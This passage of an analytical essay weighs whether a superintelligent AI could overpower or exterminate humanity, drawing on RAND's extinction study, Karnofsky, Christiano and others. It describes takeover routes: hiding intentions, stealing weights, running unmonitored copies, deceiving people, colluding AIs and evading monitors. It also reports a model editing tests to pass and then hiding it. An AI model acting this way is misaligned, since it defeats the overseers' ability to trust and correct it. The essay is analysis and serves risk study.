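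The main reply to the argument from chaos is that one can steer a system without predicting it. A cyclist can't predict which way the bicycle will wobble in ten seconds, but she can correct each wobble as it comes. A commenter on Noahpinion observes that engineers control most machines this way, with simple rules that respond quickly to deviations. Branwen quotes a saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Chaos can even make steering easier, since small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s NASA used very little fuel to redirect an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, towards a comet by nudging it at points where its path was especially sensitive.

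A planner can also avoid relying on chaotic details. A good pinball player aims for the parts of the table where the ball is easier to predict, and someone who wants a building to fall down doesn't have to predict where each brick will land.

Steering requires an agent to keep watching and acting. A machine that set a plan in motion and then hid could not correct it without some risk of revealing itself. People who notice the plan going wrong for the machine can also intervene, and chaos will amplify their interventions just as much. Chaos therefore limits long, hidden and delicate plans, but hardly affects short or robust ones.

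### Hard problems and fast computers

Another proposed limit comes from the theory of computational complexity, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. The standard example is a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through a number of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible trips. Each added city multiplies that number by at least 20, so if a computer checks every trip, making it a thousand times faster lets it handle only about two more cities in the same time.

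The technologist Ramez Naam thinks the difficulty of designing a mind may grow faster than the intelligence one is aiming at. In a passage that Branwen quotes, he supposes that it grows with the square of that intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Each generation would be less intelligent than the last, and the runaway improvement that I. J. Good imagined would not happen.

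Branwen sets out the general argument as a chain of premises, which come down to these:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are hard in the technical sense.
2. Agents can solve hard tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

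He rejects nearly all of them. The proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people seldom need those. Programmers have found the exact shortest trip through 85,900 cities, and a trip through 1.9 million places that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest. Go is very hard in the technical sense, yet machines play it far better than people do. The theory also leaves out how fast a particular computer runs and how many computers its owner can buy.

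Small advantages matter too, because they add up. Branwen's example is a match between Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 and the engine Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016. Under the Elo formula, Komodo's expected score is about 94 per cent of the points in a single game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it wins a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time.

As for Naam's calculation, an AI that wanted a successor as intelligent as itself could just copy itself. Branwen also thinks that Naam refutes a claim nobody made, because Good's and Vinge's arguments did not need intelligence to grow without end. Growth has to stop somewhere, and the question is whether it stops above the human level. Brains already give diminishing returns, since a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse and is not obviously 11 times as clever. Humans, with 86 billion neurons, still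 took over the planet.

These replies show that complexity doesn't make a large gap impossible, but they don't show that the gap will be large. Branwen himself concludes that complexity theory offers little guidance either way. Naam may also be right about speed. If each improvement needs much more computing power than the one before, a machine's progress will depend on how fast people build data centres, and people can observe that construction.

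### Mathematics and daily life

Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, once used the same theory to reassure mathematicians. He argued that some problems will always be hard for computers, so people who work on them need never fear for their jobs. The results of 2026 make this argument much less reassuring. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that the institute Epoch AI published in July 2025, when the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the one problem that no earlier system had solved.

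The rise from 5 to nearly 100 per cent in 14 months is what we would expect from Yudkowsky's picture, and the opposite of what happened in chess. In mathematics at least, it also counts against Kelly's suggestion that human ability may be close to the maximum. But a test with a top mark can't measure how far a system's ability exceeds that mark. Nor does it measure Chollet's ratio, since developers train these models on far more mathematics than anyone could read in a lifetime. It also can't measure irreducible error, because mathematical problems involve no chance. Narayanan and Kapoor could treat mathematics as another field like chess without changing their view of elections.

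Noahpinion contrasts the mathematical results with how little ordinary life has changed. Noah Smith thinks machines are now smarter than people, yet most people do the same jobs as before, employment has held up, and productivity has grown at a respectable but unremarkable rate. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, concludes that superintelligence has arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental". He thinks this is because a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts more quickly but doesn't produce new facts. The writer Ruxandra Teslo instead attributes the limited change to regulation and other friction.

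Smith takes diminishing returns to individual intelligence seriously, but doesn't expect them to keep the effects of AI small, partly because of copying and cloud laws. He also thinks machines could learn the unwritten skills of factory workers by watching them through cameras and sensors, and then test small improvements much faster than people do. If that works, it would erode one of the advantages humans still have over machines.

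The lack of upheaval in 2026 is poor evidence about how far machine intelligence could exceed ours, though it is good evidence against anyone who expected very capable machines to transform the world within months. A world near the limits of useful intelligence would look much the same at this stage as a world that is slow to adopt a powerful technology. Electricity, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, did little for the productivity of American factories until the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations opened, because owners had to rebuild their factories to make good use of it.

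Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, does not yet exist, though Smith writes that superintelligence, or whatever one wants to call it, "is certainly here". A machine that can only match a team of professional forecasters doesn't meet Bostrom's definition, however good it is at mathematics. The world has therefore not yet seen what a superintelligence would do to daily life.

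## From better plans to the death of everyone

Suppose a machine surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking. Step 3, lethality, then requires that at least one option within its reach would kill everyone. Kraus, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed against humanity among the questions the book leaves open. The answer depends on laboratories, factories and geography as well as on intelligence.

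### The RAND study

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published the most direct test of step 3, a study of AI and extinction. They set motive aside and asked whether an AI that tried to exterminate humanity could do it. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer's article in Scientific American, describes the work. The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and they tried to disprove it. They counted only methods that would kill everyone, so the collapse of civilisation did not qualify.

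They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, they expected some people to survive. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

They considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat if someone designed and spread it deliberately. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off once they heard of it. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a machine could leave nowhere to live if it had enough of them made without international monitors noticing.

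The team therefore could not fully defend its hypothesis. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard for an AI to cause, but he does not rule it out. The AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective and gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintained it were gone, because the first attack would leave survivors. The team thinks an AI that lacked any of these capabilities would fail, but that someone might build one with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

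RAND's requirement that the machine have extinction as an objective conflicts with the side-effect version of step 4. Vermeer says that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, which is surely right for missiles and designed diseases but less clear for heat. A machine that covered the continents with factories to make goods might make the planet uninhabitable without aiming to kill anyone. People would try to stop it long before then, so it would still have to deceive or overpower them and manage without their labour. Extinction as a side effect would therefore not require the objective, but it would still require the other capabilities on RAND's list.

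### Counting the survivors

Vermeer's arithmetic shows how much harder extinction is than catastrophe. If a disease kills 99.99 per cent of eight billion people, the number left is

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 people alive, a disease would have to spare no more than one person in two million. Smallpox, one of the worst diseases in history, killed about three in ten of the people it infected.

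Real disasters do not kill people at random, so the 800,000 survivors would probably include whole communities. In the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa kept ships away and nobody there died of the disease, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Communities that escape a disaster tend to escape it whole, with their families, boats and gardens. If the survivors were instead scattered at random, many would be in trouble, because a city of a million would have about 100 of them and most villages would have none.

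The same fact makes a second attack less effective. Someone who survived the first by living on a remote island would probably survive the second for the same reason, and each attack would leave behind mostly people who were hard to reach. Two attacks that each killed 99.99 per cent of people would therefore probably leave more survivors than the 80 expected if they struck independently.

### What known methods say about unknown ones

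Vermeer mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to use novel technology such as nanotechnology, but his team did not analyse it. A defender of the argument can therefore say that the study examined the wrong methods.

Part of the study still applies to any method. The number of survivors depends on how many people there are, where they live and how they behave when frightened, and these don't change with the weapon. An unforeseen method still has to reach the research stations in Antarctica and villages that take a week to reach on foot, or the machine has to kill the survivors later.

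Distance protects people when an attack has to reach them one by one or group by group, but not when the machine alters something everyone depends on, such as the composition of the air. Tegmark's removal of oxygen would be as deadly on a remote island as in Tokyo. But the atmosphere weighs about five million billion tonnes, so changing it much takes a great deal of material, energy or time, and people would probably notice. In RAND's climate scenario, the gas would reach everyone, but making enough of it in secret was difficult. A method that spread by itself, as living things do, could solve both the problem of reaching everyone and the problem of making enough in secret, which may be why defenders return so often to machines that copy themselves.

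Vermeer's team chose its three threats because people already regard them as existential risks, so the findings cannot be used to estimate whether other methods would work. Vermeer's recommendations also focus on those three threats. He opposes shutting AI down and would rather reduce nuclear stockpiles, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve surveillance for pandemics. These measures would make the listed methods harder for humans or machines to use. Pandemic surveillance might also detect an unlisted threat that made people ill slowly enough.

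### From an idea to a working device

An unlisted method has to be invented before a machine can use it. Amodei's essay on the benefits of AI, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), discusses what limits invention. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world in days and the idea that they would add little. He proposes asking how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce, as economists ask how much another pilot is worth to an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five factors that may limit what intelligence can do.

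- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, and more intelligence gives only a slightly longer forecast.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow down even inventions that work.
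- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and "pudding does not unstir".

Some of these limits would constrain a hostile machine less than Amodei's helpful one. His system would follow the rules on clinical trials, but a machine trying to kill people could ignore them. Its task would also be simpler than a doctor's in one respect, since a medicine has to help without doing harm. It would be harder in another, because a drug that fails one patient in ten can still be a success, while a method that fails to kill one person in a thousand would leave eight million alive. The machine could test parts of its method but could not rehearse the whole, and a failed attempt would warn the survivors.

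Simple arithmetic shows why faster thinking is not enough by itself. Let w be the share of a project that people spend waiting for the outside world, and suppose a machine thinks k times as fast as they do. If it runs the same experiments, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If a ten-year project includes one year of unavoidable waiting, then w, the fraction of the time spent waiting, is 0.1. A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast finishes the nine years of thinking in about eight hours, but the project still takes a year. A machine that thinks a million times as fast would finish the project less than eight hours sooner.

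Yudkowsky and Soares accept this reasoning in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the companion site to their book, but deny that w is fixed. A better thinker may see that old observations already contain the answer. It may find a quicker test, run many rough tests at once, or measure several things together and separate the results afterwards. If it cannot choose between ten guesses, it can sometimes build a device that works whichever guess is right. In the example, a machine that avoided nine-tenths of the waiting would finish in about five weeks.

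Their historical evidence is mixed. The Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and its scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved equipment. This shows that people can speed up a project once they notice what is slowing it, but the project still took 13 years.

The other example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Yudkowsky and Soares say it waited eight years for its first test on new data, the eclipse of 1919, and that the wait did science no harm because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The wait was eight years only if one counts from 1911, when Einstein first predicted how far the Sun's gravity should bend starlight. That prediction was too small by half. He corrected it in 1915 through further thought, with no new experiment and before anyone had measured the effect, so the example supports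 Yudkowsky and Soares better than their own account suggests. But astronomers had needed decades of careful observation to establish the oddity in Mercury's orbit, and planets are much simpler than living things. About nine in ten of the drugs that enter human trials fail, although their makers have already tested them in cells and animals.

Amodei himself partly supports the reply. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, but took another 25 years to see what they could do with it. The delay came from a missing idea rather than a slow experiment. He thinks a larger supply of talent could make such discoveries ten times as frequent or more, and that over time intelligence gets round most of the other limits. At ten times today's rate, a century of progress in biology would take a decade, which would still give people years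 to see what was becoming possible. The surprise attack that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would need a timescale closer to their five weeks than to Amodei's decade, or a machine that works in secret for years.

### Molecular machines

The two sides have argued longest over machines the size of molecules. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that every living cell is full of them. The protein kinesin carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells, walking at up to 200 steps a second. Ribosomes read genetic instructions and assemble proteins to order. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can copy themselves in less than a day, so tiny self-copying machines are possible.

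The next step in the argument is that engineers could do far better than nature. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful immediately. The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs all the way down the neck and back again, because no series of small improvements leads to the direct route. The forces that hold a protein in its folded shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, so proteins evolve easily but make poor building material. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler worked out what machines might do if someone could place each atom where they wanted it. One of his designs, a set of gears, has about 3,500 atoms, fewer than a molecule of haemoglobin.

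The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley attacked the idea in 2001. He argued that a molecular robot's fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around their work, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler answered that ribosomes and enzymes build things precisely without fingers. Smalley agreed, but replied that they work in water and can make only the kinds of things that living cells make. The two never settled the matter, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose factory like the one Drexler described.

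Later critics put less weight on physics and more on labour. They expect the work to take years in the laboratory, even if a superintelligence plans it, because simulation cannot replace experiments. With one of the most trusted methods in quantum chemistry, computation grows as the seventh power of the system's size, so ten times as many atoms need ten million times as much computing. Defenders reply that a designer rarely needs exact answers. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins well without solving the equations exactly. This is partly right, but AlphaFold learned from many thousands of protein shapes that biologists had spent decades measuring, and there are no such measurements for machines that nobody has made.

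Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that molecular machines are "mostly like a cognitive challenge", one that thinking can solve, and that the testing need not take long. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they describe the technologies in their book as speculative. They think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics than to predict which machines it would build.

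Even that easier prediction leaves out the timing. The laws of physics permitted jet engines in the Middle Ages, centuries before anyone could build one. Knowing that physics allows a lethal technology doesn't tell us how much work an AI would need to do to develop it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) reports that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI may become, but almost nobody has tried to work out how difficult particular technologies are. The institute suggests choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do, and estimating how long the work would take. A convenient starting point would be a billion systems as good as the best human experts. If they could build molecular machines in a few years, smarter systems could too. Otherwise, the exercise would at least clarify what people disagree about.

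There are precedents for this kind of study. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket reached it. Epoch AI, which gives this and other examples, admits that it chose them from among the successes. An estimate for molecular machines might be badly wrong, but the present dispute has none, only Yudkowsky and Soares's guess and their critics' doubts.

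They also say that their case doesn't depend on this guess, since a superintelligence would defeat humanity even without such technology. Their argument then has to show that it could win by more ordinary means.

### A crowd of ordinary minds

Karnofsky describes the ordinary ways in his Cold Takes essay. He supposes that the first AI able to do any job a person can do from a computer arrives around 2036. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. He assumes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations to train it and 10<sup>14</sup> a second to run one copy. The computing that went into training would then run copies for a total of

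10<sup>30</sup> / 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years

Whoever trained the system could therefore run 300 million copies of it for a year, each with the skills of a highly paid professional. That is equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent hardware to run more copies.

Karnofsky agrees that people could hinder the AIs by switching off their computers, but he expects the AIs to look for somewhere safe before revealing their intentions. They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting property for them, or send a company fake results while using its servers for their own purposes. Once they held a base that was hard to attack, governments might hesitate, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Human rebels and criminals have used all of these tactics. If Karnofsky is right, the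 disputes over molecular machines and over what humans can comprehend hardly matter.

*On AI Doom*, a 2026 essay, argues instead that an AI would probably have to be superintelligent to have a decent chance of taking over, because AIs have natural disadvantages and humans are resilient. Much of the disagreement comes from Karnofsky's starting point. To examine power separately from motive, he asks readers to suppose that humans "for some weird reason" keep building AI systems that coordinate against them. This is a fair way to isolate a question, but it gives the AIs a level of coordination that no human conspiracy has had. Three hundred million people could not keep a secret for a week. Copies of one system might do better because they would share the same goals, though catching one copy could expose them all. Karnofsky himself expects scattered early incidents in which AIs cause trouble,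 but doubts that people would respond strongly enough.

His conclusion is also weaker than step 3. He uses "defeat" to mean that humans could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and only the first of these is extinction.

Defeating humanity would still make extinction much easier. RAND's requirements are demanding partly because the machine has to hide its plans and attack people who can fight back. A machine that had already won would have no need to hide, and could return to remote islands as often as it liked. Campaigns to eradicate animals have often failed because governments lost interest or ran out of money, and a machine need not do either. It might not hunt the survivors at all. It could keep building, as people do when they clear a forest, until humans had nothing left to eat. They would then die out slowly, by methods they understood but could no longer stop.

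### Defenders with AI of their own

The rhinoceros comparison assumes that the victims have only their own intelligence to defend them against a superior mind. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, disputes this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he replies to Yudkowsky that an AI able to overpower everyone with nanotechnology will not appear in a world like today's, because slightly less capable systems will exist first. He argues that by then those systems will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human science, and with it human defences.

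The argument from unforeseeable methods usually concerns the gap in ability between a hostile machine and unaided humans, which may be enormous. Christiano argues that the outcome depends instead on the gap between the hostile machine and the best AI that humans can trust. If the trusted AI is six months behind, that gap equals six months of progress, however far both systems are ahead of people. It could still be large if progress is very fast.

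A hostile machine might try to escape this comparison by hiding its abilities until it is far ahead. Christiano doubts that it could, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things. A system that held back would score badly, and training would change it. He therefore expects to see something almost as impressive as molecular machines before they appear. This argument is strong for skills that developers test and reward, but weaker for skills they would never think to test.

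Christiano still thinks AI has a good chance of taking power from humans irreversibly, perhaps in an abrupt coup. If very powerful hostile systems were already running on a server farm, he thinks people would have "very little chance" of keeping control. He objects to the story of a single genius with a secret weapon, which casts doubt on the need for an unforeseen method more than on the danger.

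Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has applied a similar objection to the final stage of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence kills most or all humans. According to *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he considers the machine's use of biotechnology, hacking and persuasion, and calls its success "far from a slam dunk" because people would have defensive technology. The post replies that the machine would probably find something better than any plan people can describe. This repeats step 2 and does not show that a better plan exists. The post's stronger reply is that, in the scenario, all the defensive technology comes from AI systems, and the best of them have formed an alliance and could simply not build whatever would stop them.

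Karnofsky dismisses a balance of power for the same reason. If AI systems share goals that conflict with ours and are willing to cooperate with each other, spreading them among many companies and governments protects nobody.

How likely this is depends on whether the systems go wrong for the same reasons. Suppose humans rely on five AI systems for their defence and each has a 30 per cent chance of being disloyal. If the causes are independent, the chance that all five betray them is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.24 per cent. If the five are copies of one model, or share a flaw because they were trained the same way, the chance may be close to 30 per cent. Companies learn from one another and often train on much the same text, so complete independence is unlikely. However, two hostile systems may have different goals. Each might have as much to fear from the other's victory as humans do, and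 might betray the other in exchange for a secure place in a world that humans still ran.

Christiano adds that people can sometimes use an ally they don't trust, because in most fields it is far easier to check work than to produce it. A suspicious government could ask several machines to find faults in a design for a vaccine factory and build only what its own engineers had verified. This approach would have difficulty with designs that relied on facts the engineers didn't know, and with work that nobody had ordered because no human knew it was needed.

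To stop a machine from taking over, the defenders would have to protect power grids, armies, laboratories and governments almost everywhere. Preventing extinction during the attack would be easier, because they would need to keep only a few thousand people alive in places that could grow their own food. A much weaker set of allies might manage that. But if the machine won the wider conflict, those people would survive only as long as it left them alone.

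## What it shows that nobody can name the method

Critics of the argument think the unnamed method is a missing premise. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the geneticist Preston Estep cites a Sidney Harris cartoon in which a scientist has written "Then a miracle occurs" in the middle of a blackboard full of equations. A colleague suggests that he be more explicit about that step. The corresponding step in the extinction argument would be step 3, which goes from a very clever machine to eight billion deaths.

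Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, another review, calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. The review finds that the book offers only "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and unexamined premises.

How much evidence the claim needs depends on how probable it was to begin with. Someone who starts at odds of one to a million needs evidence that is a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false to reach even odds. Someone who starts at one to three needs a factor of only three. Reviewers who call the claim extraordinary have already given it a low starting probability, and they need a reason for doing so.

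Soares starts from the opposite position. He told Clearer Thinking that the people rushing to build ever smarter machines are doing something that looks crazy, so they should have to explain why it isn't. Governments often assign the burden of proof this way, for example by requiring a drug company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. People can use such a rule to decide what to do while the evidence is missing, but not to estimate how likely a disaster is.

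### Can anyone test the claim?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the complaint most fully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that sells AI developers simulated work tasks for training their models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about existing AI systems, though they agree that asking to see a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable. They call a theory that only makes predictions about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They point out that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be trying to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence of a plot. They conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares's method is closer to theology than to science.

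Barnett and colleagues aim their charge at step 4, the theory of how training shapes a machine's goals, and say little about unnamed weapons, but the charge fits step 3 at least as well. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that no observation can refute the bare claim that something exists, because nobody can search everywhere. "There is a lethal method that a superintelligence could find" is such a claim. Its denial is easy to test, since one working example would refute it, and the RAND team put its hypothesis in that form.

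A claim can be unfalsifiable in Popper's sense and still be true. In 1600 no European could have refuted the statement that black swans exist, and in 1697 Dutch sailors found some in Australia. Popper also allowed that a well-tested law can rule out an existence claim, such as the claim that there is a perpetual-motion machine. So the charge of unfalsifiability doesn't show that step 3 is false, or even improbable. It does show that defenders can't count the lack of a refutation as support for step 3.

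Soares answered a similar complaint in the interview with an analogy. Suppose a country is choosing a dictator, and some people fear that the candidate would become a despot. His supporters propose watching him run a small village for a week, and he behaves very well. The worried people reply that they expected this too, because even a would-be despot behaves well while others are watching and he has no army. The supporters then call their theory unfalsifiable.

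Soares is right that a test can't distinguish between two theories that predict the same result. But if a well-behaved chatbot is therefore no evidence that training works, it is no evidence of hidden alien drives either. The villagers could also design a better test, for example by letting the candidate believe he already commands the army. AI developers can try something similar in simulations, as long as the system doesn't realise it is in one.

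Soares also thinks that some evidence already distinguishes between the theories. The model Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes cheated on programming tasks by editing the tests that its program was supposed to pass. When a user objected, it apologised and then did it again in a way that was harder to notice. Barnett and colleagues reply that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares list is distinctly human, not alien. People do cheat and cover it up, so this example is only weak evidence about whether the model's drives are human or alien.

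Barnett and colleagues also overstate their case when they say that the theory explains data only after the fact. Aaronson notes in a blog post about the book that AI systems have lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked their own evaluation criteria, and that Yudkowsky warned of both decades ago. These predictions support step 4, but they have no bearing on whether a lethal method exists.

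Yudkowsky has also named a method and a date. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". A forecast without a method or a date can't fail this way, which gives readers some reason to be suspicious of it. But Shariatmadari also thinks that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed forecast is a reason to give less weight to Yudkowsky's confidence, but not to arguments that other people can check.

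### Why a detailed story is less likely

Yudkowsky and Soares do tell one story in detail. Their fictional AI, Sable, gets round its safety guardrails, steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. In Kraus's summary it then improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and launches probes into space. If each of these nine steps has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the previous ones have, the chance of the whole story is 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or about 13 per cent.

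Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, so a story can be improbable even if every step in it is likely. The general claim that some method would work includes this story and all the others, so it can't be less probable than any of them. Defenders complain that critics ask for an example and then reject the general claim because they find a flaw in the example. The complaint is fair, since Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they don't expect this particular scenario, as The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains.

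People easily mistake a more detailed prediction for a more likely one. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though a suspension after an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The same mistake can also help the defenders, because a vivid story like Sable's may persuade readers more than it should.

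The defenders' complaint does not always hold, because a flaw in one story sometimes affects all the others. Suppose a machine has 20 possible methods, each with a 5 per cent chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. But suppose every method depends on the machine staying hidden while it prepares, and it has a 10 per cent chance of doing that. Then the probability that at least one works is at most 10 per cent. Each method can still have a 5 per cent chance overall, if it has a 50 per cent chance of working once the machine has stayed hidden.

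A critic should therefore look for obstacles that any method would face, rather than those specific to Sable's story. Kraus suggests several. A model would have trouble hiding its intentions if developers responded seriously when it started to think in a language they couldn't read, and trouble escaping if they secured its weights. Cheap AI monitors could also read its memory and emails. These measures would hinder methods that nobody has thought of, provided those methods also require secrecy or escape. Securing biology laboratories, which Kraus also suggests, would help only against methods that use biology.

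### Thirty clever aliens

If details make a story less likely, a defender of the argument should use as few as possible. The blogger Dynomight tried this in 2025 by comparing AI to the arrival of aliens. Thirty of them land on Earth with an IQ of 300, which here just means far cleverer than any human. No more ships are coming, they have no better technology than we do, and they don't breed much faster. Few people would say this would definitely be fine. An AI that clever might well arrive in the next few decades, so we can't say AI will definitely be fine either.

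Most people would want to keep an eye on the aliens, even though the comparison doesn't mention a weapon and they have none in mind. The reviewer in The Argument has a similar intuition from being a parent. Young children will lie to one parent about what the other said, without realising that parents can text each other. The reviewer would hope that any being with a comparable advantage over adults was friendly.

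People had made the comparison with aliens before. Daily Maverick (2024) quotes a warning from the scientist Jared Diamond that extraterrestrials might treat us as we have treated unfamiliar humans and apes, which includes killing, infecting, conquering and enslaving us, and pickling our skulls. Diamond could foresee these kinds of treatment from human behaviour without knowing anything about the visitors' technology, though most of what he listed would not amount to extinction.

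One of Dynomight's readers, commenting on frontpage, a site that copies discussions from Hacker News, didn't see how 30 aliens without superior technology could end civilisation. Others replied that somebody rich might clone the aliens, or that within ten years the aliens would be running a computer company and would have the best technology. These replies make the scenario more frightening by adding details, which Dynomight wanted to avoid. When a reader suggested adding that the AI could reproduce, Dynomight worried that this would increase the "surface area of disagreement".

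Another commenter objected that people can switch off a computer program but not an alien. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025) adds that people have chances to shape an AI that they would never have with an alien civilisation. That difference weakens the comparison, because much of our fear of the aliens comes from knowing nothing about what they want. The comparison also starts with the aliens already here, so it gives no evidence about whether an AI that clever will ever arrive.

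In a reply to a reader, the blogger Dynomight personally considers the risk from AI "quite large" but says the minimal argument definitely doesn't imply this. The alien analogy supports only the weak conclusion.

### What a failed search is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much reassurance people should take from looking for a lethal method and finding none. Let H be the hypothesis that a lethal method exists that a superintelligence could find. Let m be the probability that human searchers would miss such a method if it existed. To keep things simple, suppose that the searchers never report a method that wouldn't work. After they come back with nothing,

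P(H | nothing found) = P(H) × m / (P(H) × m + 1 − P(H))

Suppose we start with P(H) = 0.5. If human searchers would miss such a method 80 per cent of the time, the result is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If they would miss it only 20 per cent of the time, the result is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The table adds two other starting points.

| Probability of H before the search | After, if searchers miss 20% | After, if searchers miss 80% | After, if searchers miss 100% |
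|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.9 |

The last column is for a defender who says the method is completely beyond us. A failed search then leaves P(H) unchanged, as the defender wants, but the defender still has to support the starting value some other way. The more firmly someone insists that humans could never find the method, the more their case depends on that other support.

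Insisting that no human could find the method also weakens the argument. "A lethal method exists that no human could find" is more specific than "a lethal method exists", so it can't be more probable and is presumably less so. Yudkowsky and Soares can use the same rule to answer critics of their Sable scenario, but it applies to their own claim here.

A starting value of 0.5 isn't neutral, because it depends on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who knows nothing might give equal weight to "a method exists" and "no method exists", and get 0.5. With no more knowledge, they could instead give equal weight to four possibilities (a biological method, a chemical one, some other method, or none at all) and get 0.75. A better-supported value would have to come from evidence, for example about what physics permits or how hard it is to reach every last human.

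The value of m is just as hard to choose. Past technological surprises suggest that specialists can miss an important fact for years, so m is surely well above zero. More searching would lower it, but by less than if the teams worked independently, because they would have read the same journals and would tend to miss the same things. If each of ten teams would miss an existing method 80 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 11 per cent if they work independently, and higher if their mistakes overlap.

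Searchers have also found some possible methods. The RAND team could not rule out extinction through an engineered pandemic or a deliberate release of greenhouse gases. People who find a dangerous method often have good reasons to keep quiet about it. In 2011, after two laboratories had made bird flu spread between ferrets, an American advisory board asked them to leave the details out of their papers, though it later agreed to the publication of revised versions. The lack of a published method for causing extinction is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than a real failure to find one would be.

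None of the numbers in the table is a probability of extinction, which also depends on steps 1 and 4.

### Giving a number to the unlisted

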